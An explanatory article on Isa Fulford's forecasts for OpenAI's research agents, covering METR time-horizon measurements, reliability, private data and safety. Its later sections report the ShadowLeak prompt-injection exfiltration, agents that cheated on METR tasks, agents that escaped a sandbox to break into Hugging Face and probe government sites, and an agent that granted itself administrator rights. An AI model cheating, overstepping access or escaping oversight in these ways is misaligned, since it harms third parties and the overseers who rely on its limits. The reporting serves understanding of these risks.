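# Isa Fulford's outlook for research agents and the automation of knowledge work

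## Isa Fulford, Deep Research and what she predicted

Isa Fulford is an AI researcher who helped create Deep Research, which OpenAI released on 2 February 2025. A user types in a question, such as which gene therapies for haemophilia have been approved in the United States. Deep Research then spends five to thirty minutes searching the web, reading what it finds and running any calculations it needs, and writes a report with citations.

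Deep Research is a research agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps of searching, reading and analysis to answer a request. An ordinary chatbot answers from its training, perhaps with one quick search. A research agent reads a page, uses it to decide what to look for next, and may repeat this hundreds of times. Much office work involves the same process. OpenAI built Deep Research for people who do knowledge work, meaning paid work that consists mainly of finding, judging and presenting information, such as market analysts, consultants and scientists writing literature reviews. In talks and interviews in 2025, Fulford described what she expected agents to do next, from reading their users' private files to starting work that nobody had asked for.

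Fulford has been at OpenAI since 2022, according to The Org's undated profile page *Isa Fulford*, and worked there on post-training, the stage at which a company trains a general language model further for particular uses. The credits of OpenAI's *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025), the Portuguese edition of the launch announcement, list her and Zhiqing (Edward) Sun as the two research leads. On 17 July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which combined Deep Research with Operator, an agent from January of that year that clicks, types and fills in forms on websites. OpenAI merged the two partly because many of the requests people sent to Operator were really research requests, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Futurism identifies Fulford as the research lead of ChatGPT agent too. The public record of her views is mostly from 2025, so by December 2026 her forecasts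 have had between seventeen and twenty-two months to come true.

### How OpenAI built Deep Research

The project grew out of reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024. Fulford explained the training behind it in a talk at the OpenAI Forum, the company's events programme for its user community, and OpenAI (2025) posted the transcript on 28 March. The model receives a problem, produces a chain of thought and gives an answer. If the answer is right, the model earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes similar chains of thought more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning. After a very large number of problems, o1 had picked up habits that nobody had programmed, such as correcting its own errors or trying a second strategy when the first one failed. It also did better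 the longer it had to think.

OpenAI was training these models mostly on mathematics, science and code. Around the beginning of 2024, Fulford and her colleagues began to wonder whether the same method would work on tasks that many people do all day, instead of hoping that skill at mathematics would carry over. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an episode of the investment firm's podcast *Training Data* recorded about three weeks after the launch, she recalled building a first demonstration with two colleagues, Yash Patil and Thomas Dimson. It involved no new training. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a newsletter summary of a talk she gave in May, the three prompted existing models to show colleagues what the product might look like. Web research was a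 good first subject partly because the agent could be read-only, able to look things up but not to buy, send, change or delete anything. In July, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Fulford said the research team had stayed at three or four people for most of the project.

For the real version, the team started from an early form of o3, the successor to o1, and gave it two tools, which Sun described at the Forum. One was a simplified browser that could only search, click links and scroll. The other ran code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a faulty program can do no damage. The model learned to alternate between thinking and using the tools. To rank countries at the Tokyo Olympics by the share of their medals that were gold, for instance, it would look up the medal table, reason about what it found, and write a few lines of code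 to do the division.

Then it needed tasks to practise on. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the wider release, describes browsing tasks that range from questions with a known answer, which a computer can mark, to open-ended requests, each with a rubric that sets out what a good response should contain. A second reasoning model did the marking.

Sun gave the Forum audience one of the questions. The task was to find the title of a paper published between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, whose first two authors were at Google Research, whose third author was at New York University, and whose last author was at both Google Research and Brown University. A search engine can't answer this directly. The model might write a program to collect every EMNLP paper from those six years, extract the authors' names, and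 then search for each person to find out where they worked at the time. This would take a person a tedious afternoon, but a grader can check the answer immediately because it is a single title. The reward depends only on getting the title right, so the model is free to discover a better method than the one its trainers had in mind.

A market analysis has no single correct answer, so the reward depends on how good the rubric is and how carefully the grading model applies it. A fluent mistake that the grader misses earns the same credit as a true statement. Sun said in July that the team could reliably improve the model on a task as long as it could judge whether the result was good. The method's reach therefore depends on which tasks can be graded well, which matters for forecasts about medicine or scientific research. Fulford told the Forum that when the team read the model's medical work,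 they did not necessarily know whether it was accurate, and were glad to see real experts check it.

### Why she thinks a script is not enough

Many developers instead build agents as a chart of steps, in which human-written code fixes the overall order and a language model makes the decisions at certain points. Josh Tobin, who led the Deep Research product with Fulford and joined her in the February interview, had worked this way at his own start-up. He said this produced a prototype quickly but failed in real use, because he and his colleagues could not foresee every situation the model would meet. The models also made these decisions poorly because they had never been trained on them.

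Fulford's own argument was that a research plan has to change with what turns up. You cannot know beforehand that the obvious source will be five years old, or that a passing remark on a forum will lead to a better one. She did not think anyone could write a script as flexible as what a model learns from practising the entire job. In this approach, called end-to-end training, developers train the model on whole tasks, with its tools, so that it chooses the steps itself. She still thought scripting made a lot of sense for a specific and fairly predictable workflow. Tobin added that firm prohibitions, such as keeping a model away from a certain database, belong in ordinary code.

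The results OpenAI published at launch were impressive but could not settle the argument about scripts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of some 3,000 expert-level questions across more than a hundred subjects, Deep Research scored 26.6% and o1 scored 9.1%. But Deep Research had a newer base model, a browser and a code tool as well as the special training, so the gap can't be attributed to the training alone. Its lead over the previous best system was much smaller on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of browsing and reasoning, where it scored 67.4% against 63.6%. A better test would compare Deep Research with the same o3 model in a well-made script, but OpenAI published no such comparison with the launch. When the *Training Data* hosts asked how much of the effect came from live web access and how much from reasoning, Fulford called it "definitely a combination" and credited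 much of the analytical ability to o3 itself.

ChatGPT agent offers better support, at least for the idea that the method carries over to new tools. The team gave a model a visual browser and a virtual computer, trained it the same way, and let it work out when to use each one. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts online, the company reported a score of 68.9%, 17.4 percentage points above Deep Research. In July, Fulford said these methods could go a great deal further, "but we probably need other things too."

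### The forecasts

At the Forum, Fulford placed Deep Research within OpenAI's five stages of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents that take actions, innovators that help to invent things, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. She regarded it as a move into the third stage and a step towards the fourth, since anyone doing original research in a field must first be able to summarise what others have found. Her more specific forecasts concern the progress between those stages.

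| Subject | What Fulford expected | When and where |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | With more time to think, models will tackle harder and harder problems | March 2025, OpenAI Forum |
| Private and paid sources | Deep Research should also search users' private data and subscriptions | February 2025, Sequoia Capital; March 2025, OpenAI Forum |
| Actions | Agents will go beyond gathering information, and in time handle any task people do on a computer | May 2025, Inference by Sequoia; July 2025, Sequoia Capital |
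| Personalisation and memory | Both will be very important for agents | July 2025, Sequoia Capital |
| Work started without a request | Agents should do things for users before being asked | July 2025, Sequoia Capital |
| One general agent | A single agent, like a very good chief of staff, would be easiest to use | July 2025, Sequoia Capital |
| Help for professionals | Busy doctors will save time, or get searches they had no time to do | February 2025, Sequoia Capital |

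Several catchier lines from the same conversations came from her colleagues. Tobin said that agents might give people back from one to twenty-five per cent of their time, and he thought no jobs were at risk. Casey Chu, who came to ChatGPT agent from the Operator team, predicted "longer and longer tasks". Sun called the agent superhuman at some research tasks, based on a data-science benchmark.

Such lines are easily attributed to the wrong speaker. The Forum transcript has no speaker names, only the moments when Fulford and Sun hand over to each other, and it is rough enough to turn "chain of thought" into "champsot". IT Brief New Zealand quotes Fulford as saying that members find the clarifying questions useful for refining their research, but the host said it while introducing her. The newsletter account of the May talk also needs care because Claude 3.7, a language model, wrote it and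 an editor then tidied it up. Its list of next steps agrees with what Fulford said elsewhere and with OpenAI's own announcements, so it can support the substance of a forecast but not the wording. The talk itself is on video, as Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* (2025). She also made "predictions for agent capabilities" in No Priors' *Inside Deep Research with Isa Fulford* (2025), a podcast episode from 24 April, according to the show notes, which don't give the predictions themselves.

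The settings were also friendly. Fulford spoke either at her employer's own event or to people who invest in technology companies, and she had been a scout for Sequoia, the firm behind *Training Data*. Nobody pressed her very hard on what might go wrong, although she raised some possible problems herself.

Most of Fulford's forecasts described work her own team planned to do, so they would come true if the team shipped it. On launch day, three weeks before her first interview, OpenAI announced that Deep Research would connect to subscription and internal sources, and that the company meant to combine it with Operator. When Fulford said the model "should also be able to search private data", she was describing a product plan. She was also in a position to know the schedule. In March, she told the Forum that free users would get Deep Research very soon, and by 24 April they had five queries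 a month.

A plan usually includes a prediction, meaning a claim about something the speaker does not control. OpenAI can decide to let an agent read a company's files, but it does not control whether the agent will understand them or whether the company will trust it with them. Fulford's forecast about doctors is nearly all prediction, because it depends on what happens in hospitals, and she had only early reports from enthusiastic users to go on. Her forecast about longer tasks depends on a technical trend that might have levelled off. The single general agent was closer to a preference, since she noted that people disagreed about it and said only that it seemed easiest for the user.

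She attached no probabilities to these predictions, and almost no dates. She described improvements to browsing and analysis as "short term" and said unprompted work would come "in future". She came closest to a deadline in the quick-fire round of the February interview, when the hosts asked which kind of application would break out that year. Tobin said agents, and Fulford said she had been about to give the same answer. None of them defined "breaking out". These forecasts are too loose to score numerically, but we can still check whether each thing she predicted now exists, how well it works, and whether the people it was meant for use it.

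## Longer tasks and the reliability of the results

Fulford based her forecast about longer tasks on how reasoning models had behaved in training. She told the OpenAI Forum that since o1 did better the longer it thought, even more thinking time should let models "tackle harder and harder problems". Long tasks also require models to correct their own errors, as o1 had learned to do. People who spend a day on a market analysis make many mistakes but still finish because they notice most of them. An agent that can't notice its mistakes becomes less reliable with each step.

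### Running time and difficulty

Deep Research took up to thirty minutes to produce a report. In July 2025, Casey Chu told Sequoia Capital that ChatGPT agent had run for an hour on one task, which he thought was the longest run he had seen. Sun said this was possible partly because the agent documents its work as it goes, so it can continue past the limit on how much text a language model can hold at once.

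Fulford and Yash Kumar, who led the engineering and product side of ChatGPT agent, gave a joint interview to the technology show TBPN on the day it launched. They expected agents to handle tasks lasting several days as reliability improved, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI engineers demo ChatGPT Agent handling multi-step tasks* (2025). This automated summary credits them jointly, so the expectation can't be attributed to Fulford alone.

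A long run doesn't necessarily mean that a task is hard. An agent might take an hour because websites are slow, or finish a person's afternoon of work in ten minutes. Some quick jobs are also surprisingly difficult for it. Fulford said in July that picking a date from a calendar menu was, for some reason, "just the hardest task". The time a person would need is a better measure of what an agent can do, though it also has problems.

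OpenAI tested Deep Research on expert-level tasks in fields such as finance, law, engineering and policy, and experts judged whether its answers were satisfactory. The team then compared the pass rate with estimates of how many hours each task would take an expert and how much it was worth economically. Fulford told the Forum that the pass rate was more closely related to economic value than to hours. She concluded that what is hard for models is "not the same as what humans find time-consuming".

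This complicates any forecast that moves from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks and then to whole jobs. Finding a conference paper from its authors' employers takes a person an afternoon, but most of that is clicking and copying. Deciding which of two contradictory sales figures to believe might take an experienced analyst five minutes, and a client may care much more about it. If hours are a poor guide to what agents find difficult, an agent could master many week-long searches and still fail at some five-minute decisions. Fulford didn't say how strong the two correlations were or how many tasks the team used, so the result is a reason to be cautious about measuring difficulty in hours, but not enough to justify replacing that measure.

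### How METR measures progress

The best-known evidence on task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, which introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent runs.

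In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached about two hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". Going from 59 minutes to twelve hours in about a year means doubling every three or four months. METR enlarged its set of tasks during that year, but when METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with the new set, most of the results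 stayed within the old margins of error.

So Fulford was right about the direction, at least for software, and progress was faster than the trend at the time suggested. The exact horizons are much less certain. METR had almost run out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models, and Cotra gave a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. That March, METR (2026) showed that leaving out the tasks anyone could find online cut the model's horizon from about twelve hours to about seven. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

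Cheating made the measurements even harder. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

The rate of growth has held up better. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a steady doubling can be misleading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found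 that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's experts had pointed to a similar problem with a different set of tasks.

A bigger difficulty for Fulford's forecast is that METR's tasks aren't much like research reports. They are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent has succeeded. Reinforcement learning also works best under these conditions. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running the automatic checks.

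METR tried to close some of this gap in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported on a wider range of tests. The new tasks were longer, and some were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A market analysis is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, since nobody can run a test to check whether the evidence has been weighed sensibly.

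In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. Fulford and Kumar's expectation about tasks of several days therefore looks about right for well-defined programming, but is still unproven for research.

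Data from inside the AI companies are another reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from using extrapolations instead of METR's own measurements, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and real work is messier than a benchmark.

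### Succeeding reliably

Few managers would keep an analyst who failed at half of their assignments. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out what a 50% horizon might mean for stricter standards. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. This is also how radioactive decay works. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

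S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

If the horizon is eight hours, the agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a twenty-four-hour task. Rearranging the formula gives the length of the longest task it can complete with probability p, t = T × log₂(1/p). For an 80% chance of success, the task can be at most about 2.6 hours long, and for a 99% chance, about seven minutes.

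Ord modeled a long task as a chain of smaller ones, all of which have to succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If horizons double every seven months, the model implies that agents will do tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about four years after they first manage them half the time. A doubling time of four months would reduce the wait to about two years.

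This model wouldn't hold for an agent that had learned to correct its errors, because a mistake wouldn't always make it fail. Ord noticed that people seemed to do better than his formula predicted. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

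Hamilton (2026) then reanalysed METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change during a task. The formula becomes S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k), where T is the 50% horizon. When k is 1, this is Ord's model, and when k is below 1, failures become rarer as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he tested. They clustered around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate.

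For the same eight-hour horizon, the three values of k give very different results:

| Failure rate during the task | 80% success up to | 99% success up to | Chance of completing a 24-hour task | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 2 hours 35 minutes | 7 minutes | 12.5% | 3% |
| Falling, as in typical AI agents (k = 0.6) | 1 hour 13 minutes | 25 seconds | 26% | 16% |
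| Falling faster, as in people (k = 0.37) | 22 minutes | Under 1 second | 35% | 28% |

A failure rate that falls as a task goes on improves the odds of completing a week's work but makes short tasks less dependable, because more of the failures happen early. The 99% column shouldn't be taken literally, because no one has enough data to measure such high reliability. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing results about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. The 80% column is better supported. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of about twelve hours at 50% success but only a little over one hour at 80%. Ord's original formula would have given nearly four hours at 80%.

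There is only weak evidence that the error correction Fulford described explains the falling failure rate. If training were making agents steadily better at recovering from mistakes, we would expect k to fall from one generation of models to the next. Hamilton found that more powerful models failed less often overall, but that k didn't fall along with the failure rate. He had limited data, especially for the weaker models, so this finding could change.

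Ord had pointed out another possible cause. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length. An agent fails the hard ones early on, so the attempts still going after several hours are mostly at easy tasks, and the average failure rate falls even if the agent never fixes a mistake. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again could help with the mixed group, but is unlikely to help with the tasks it always fails.

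An agent also has to notice an error before it can correct it. This is easier with code than with a report, because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test, while a false sentence produces no such signal.

### Mistakes in a finished report

OpenAI's BrowseComp test shows what an agent can achieve through persistence when the answer is easy to check. Fulford co-wrote the paper that introduced it in April 2025. The test has 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find. Human testers, working without AI, gave up on most of the questions after two hours of searching and answered about 29%. Deep Research got 51.5% right, and its accuracy rose as the researchers let it use more computing power. This supports Fulford's claim about thinking time, at least for searching. But the questions resemble some that OpenAI trained the agent on, and finding one obscure fact is a much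 narrower task than writing several pages in which every statement is true.

Fulford told the Forum that Deep Research had done better than OpenAI's other models on tests of hallucination, where a model presents false statements as fact, but that it could still invent facts or draw the wrong inference. It sometimes struggled to tell authoritative sources from rumours, and its confidence in a statement didn't always match the chance that the statement was true. During the questions afterwards, one of the two presenters added that if you asked it to research fifty things, it might only research ten.

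These weaknesses become more serious as reports get longer. If a report makes a hundred factual statements, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains no errors is 37%. At 95% accuracy per statement, the chance falls below 1%. In practice, errors are often connected. An agent that accepts a rumour in its first few minutes may spend the next twenty building on it, so that one mistake affects the whole analysis.

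Citations help with some of these errors more than others. If an agent has invented a figure, a reader can open the cited page and see that it isn't there. If the agent has trusted a rumour, the page will contain what the report claims, and the reader needs some knowledge of the subject to realise the source is bad.

Good calibration would make checking much quicker. If an agent could reliably pick out its five most doubtful statements out of a hundred, the reader could concentrate on those and skim the rest. With a poorly calibrated agent, the reader has to treat every confident sentence as a possible mistake. Web access doesn't seem to fix poor calibration, since the models that could browse were worse calibrated on BrowseComp than those that couldn't.

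## Private data, tools and actions

An agent with access to a user's email and credit card can do harm before anyone reads its output, while a false sentence in a report does harm only if somebody believes it. Fulford's team started Deep Research as a read-only agent partly because it raised fewer safety questions than one that could act, according to Inference by Sequoia's summary of her talk in May 2025. She wanted to add access to private files and paywalled sources next, and then the ability to take actions.

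Users wanted the same things. In July 2025, Fulford told Sequoia Capital that access to paywalled sources was one of the biggest requests for Deep Research. Its simple browser couldn't fill in forms, while Operator could get past a login page but was worse at reading long articles. Casey Chu recalled people asking Operator to research a trip and then book it, which required the strengths of both products.

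### Several tools on one computer

ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. It has a text browser that reads pages quickly, much as Deep Research did, and a visual browser that displays them as a person would see them, so that the agent can click, scroll and fill in forms. A terminal lets it run code, analyse files and produce spreadsheets or slides. Connectors link it to the user's accounts, such as Gmail, GitHub or Google Drive.

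Edward Sun described how the agent might book a restaurant. It might read about restaurants in the text browser, switch to the visual browser to look at photos of the food and check which tables are free, and then make the booking. Because all these tools share the same files, the agent could also download a file, rework it in the terminal and open the result in a browser.

OpenAI reported that the agent scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing real spreadsheets, compared with 20% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people.

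The connectors were read-only at launch. The agent could use one to summarise an inbox, but to send an email the user had to log in to the site through the visual browser. A year later, OpenAI released a successor, ChatGPT Work, that could act across a user's apps and files (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). It can also operate the programs on the user's own computer.

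| | Deep Research at launch, February 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | ChatGPT Work, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Files the user attaches | Connected accounts and websites the user logs in to | Connected accounts, company systems and files on the user's computer |
| Actions | None | Clicking, typing and buying on websites | Also working in connected apps and desktop programs |
| What starts a task | A request | A request, which can repeat on a schedule | A request, a schedule or an event such as a new email |

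Fulford's forecasts about private data and actions have therefore come true as descriptions of what OpenAI sells.

### The chief of staff

Fulford preferred a single agent, like a chief of staff who could route any request correctly, and there was also a technical argument for this. Sun said that skills carried over in training, so practice at research also helped with operating websites and making slides. It therefore made sense to train one underlying model and, if necessary, give it a particular role later through instructions. Chu had noticed the agent opening the terminal to work out a budget during a shopping task, which it could do without being a dedicated "financial analyst" agent.

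OpenAI has since released both kinds. In April 2026 it introduced agents that a team builds once for a particular job and then shares (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT Work, released in July, is closer to the chief of staff, but it shares the desktop app with an ordinary chat mode and the coding agent Codex, and users still have to know which of the three to open. How people use Codex may be better evidence for Fulford's view. Although Codex is a specialist, over a million of its more than five million weekly users in July were using it for work other than software development.

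Fulford wanted agents to do things "without you having to even ask in the first place". So far this has happened only in part. ChatGPT Work can watch for new messages in Slack or Microsoft Teams, update a slide deck to match and send the important changes to colleagues while the user is away. But someone has to set this up first, whereas a good chief of staff would notice that a contract was about to expire without being told to watch for it.

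Fulford also considered memory very important, but OpenAI switched it off for ChatGPT agent at launch for safety reasons, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents hosted at MIT. According to the entry, the agent later gained access to past chats and stored memories.

### Finishing the task and doing harm on the way

The main danger, which Fulford raised herself, is that an agent able to act in the world might complete its task but "take a lot of harmful actions along the way". Asked to buy something, it might buy a hundred different options to make sure the user was satisfied. One of them would probably suit, so a grader that checked only for a suitable purchase would give the agent full marks.

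Chu also warned that the internet is full of scammers and that the agent "can get fooled". A deceived agent is working for somebody else, so it calls for different defences from an overeager agent that has misjudged what its user wants.

OpenAI trained the agent to ask permission before any step with real consequences, such as a purchase, and to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers. Users had to watch when the agent sent an email. They could interrupt it at any time or take over the browser, and OpenAI did not record what they typed while in control, so the model never saw their passwords. A separate monitor followed the agent's work and stopped it if anything looked suspicious. Chu compared this to antivirus software that the company could update when it discovered a new attack. Teams inside and outside OpenAI also tried to make the agent misbehave before its release, and the company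 offered rewards to people who found further weaknesses.

Several of these protections rely on the model's judgment. Josh Tobin said in February that firm prohibitions belong in ordinary code, but an agent trained to ask permission has to recognise that a step is consequential before it will ask. Human supervision is also harder to maintain when the product's main attraction is that users can leave it alone for hours. ChatGPT Work lets users decide when it needs their approval, and it adds "auto-review", in which a second AI model takes over part of the user's supervision by checking important actions before they happen.

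OpenAI also took precautions over biology, because an agent that speeds up research could help someone make a weapon faster. The company's internal safety rules define a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached this level but treated it as if it had. It therefore trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and ran automatic checks on its conversations at all times. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carried out outside tests. The rating concerned what a malicious user might do with the agent, not the hundred purchases.

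### How a read-only agent can leak

Fulford thought that Deep Research's read-only design put "kind of a limit" on what it could do, including its ability to leak private information. The design does limit purchases and deletions, but it limits leaks much less.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a page, file or message for an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, explained that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out. The attacker plants instructions for what to take, and the agent sends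 it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft.

Even an agent that can't send email has an outward channel if it can browse the web, because opening a page means contacting the server that hosts it. Deep Research therefore had two of Willison's three ingredients from the beginning, since it read strangers' web pages and contacted their servers. Connecting it to a private inbox added the third. On Fulford's roadmap, the risk of this kind of theft came with the step to private data, before the agent could buy or change anything.

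Researchers at the security company Radware showed this danger was real with a flaw they called ShadowLeak. If a user had connected an email account and asked Deep Research to summarise the inbox, a malicious message could make the agent send personal information to an attacker. The user didn't have to open the message or click on anything. The leak took place on OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer would have almost no chance of detecting it. Radware demonstrated the attack with Gmail but warned that other connectors, including Google Drive and SharePoint, could be vulnerable in the same way.

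Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware knew of no attacker who had used it. OpenAI said it was continually improving its defences against prompt injection and welcomed such research. ChatGPT agent came out between the report and the fix. When Fulford described the read-only limit in July, OpenAI had already received evidence against relying on it, though she may not have known about the report.

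In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a December 2025 post about its web browser, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In September 2026 the company described a new form that spreads like a computer worm, with each deceived agent passing the malicious text on to others. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI had seen this only in simulations.

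Willison's argument suggests removing one of the three ingredients, but each is hard to give up. A research agent that can't read strangers' text can't do much research, and without private files it loses what Fulford wanted to add. For a company, limiting how the agent can send data out probably sacrifices the least. ChatGPT Work lets administrators restrict network access and sensitive actions. In 2025, OpenAI advised ordinary users to disconnect any account that a task didn't need.

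An agent that can act can still do more damage in a successful attack than one that only reads. If it has write access, an attacker can trick it into deleting files as well as leaking them. But for anyone with confidential records, an agent that only reads is not much safer, because a company can often reverse a mistaken purchase but can't undo the leak of a customer list.

### Agents that left their test environments

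In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox without direct internet access. Some of them got out, inferred that the answers to the test might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented". According to OpenAI's later technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 components of Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

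Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and reported it to the police before learning where it came from. OpenAI had missed an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but decided they didn't have to stop it.

OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model responsible for most of the intrusion, paused training for two weeks and announced tighter security in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents during testing. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some cases agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

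Other cases looked more like office work. Agents gathering information from US federal websites found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that other agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task got around the new restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes. OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models for a second time, while ChatGPT stayed available to the public.

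Commentators disagreed about what to call the Hugging Face attack. Booth reported that observers saw it as the first real case of losing control of an AI system. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not "gone rogue" and had simply cheated at the job it was given. Both descriptions fit Fulford's warning quite well, because the agents did the damage while pursuing their assigned task.

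The July test is poor evidence of how often an office agent will misbehave. OpenAI had told the models to attack software, removed safeguards that its customers' agents have, and let some of them work far longer than its public products allow. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and most of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. When OpenAI retested the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own results from hacking tasks, so they don't show how often an agent would fail when summarising emails.

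But the same habit also appeared in more ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. It spent a long time looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to break through to the internet. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the test machine and changed the time.

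OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which became more common during one training run. The freedom to discover unexpected methods, which had made Deep Research good at finding obscure papers, also led to methods that nobody wanted. Office agents constantly run into missing files and expired logins. The tests give companies a good reason to limit what an agent can access when that happens, even if the results can't show how often it would try to get around the obstacle.

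### How much autonomy to allow

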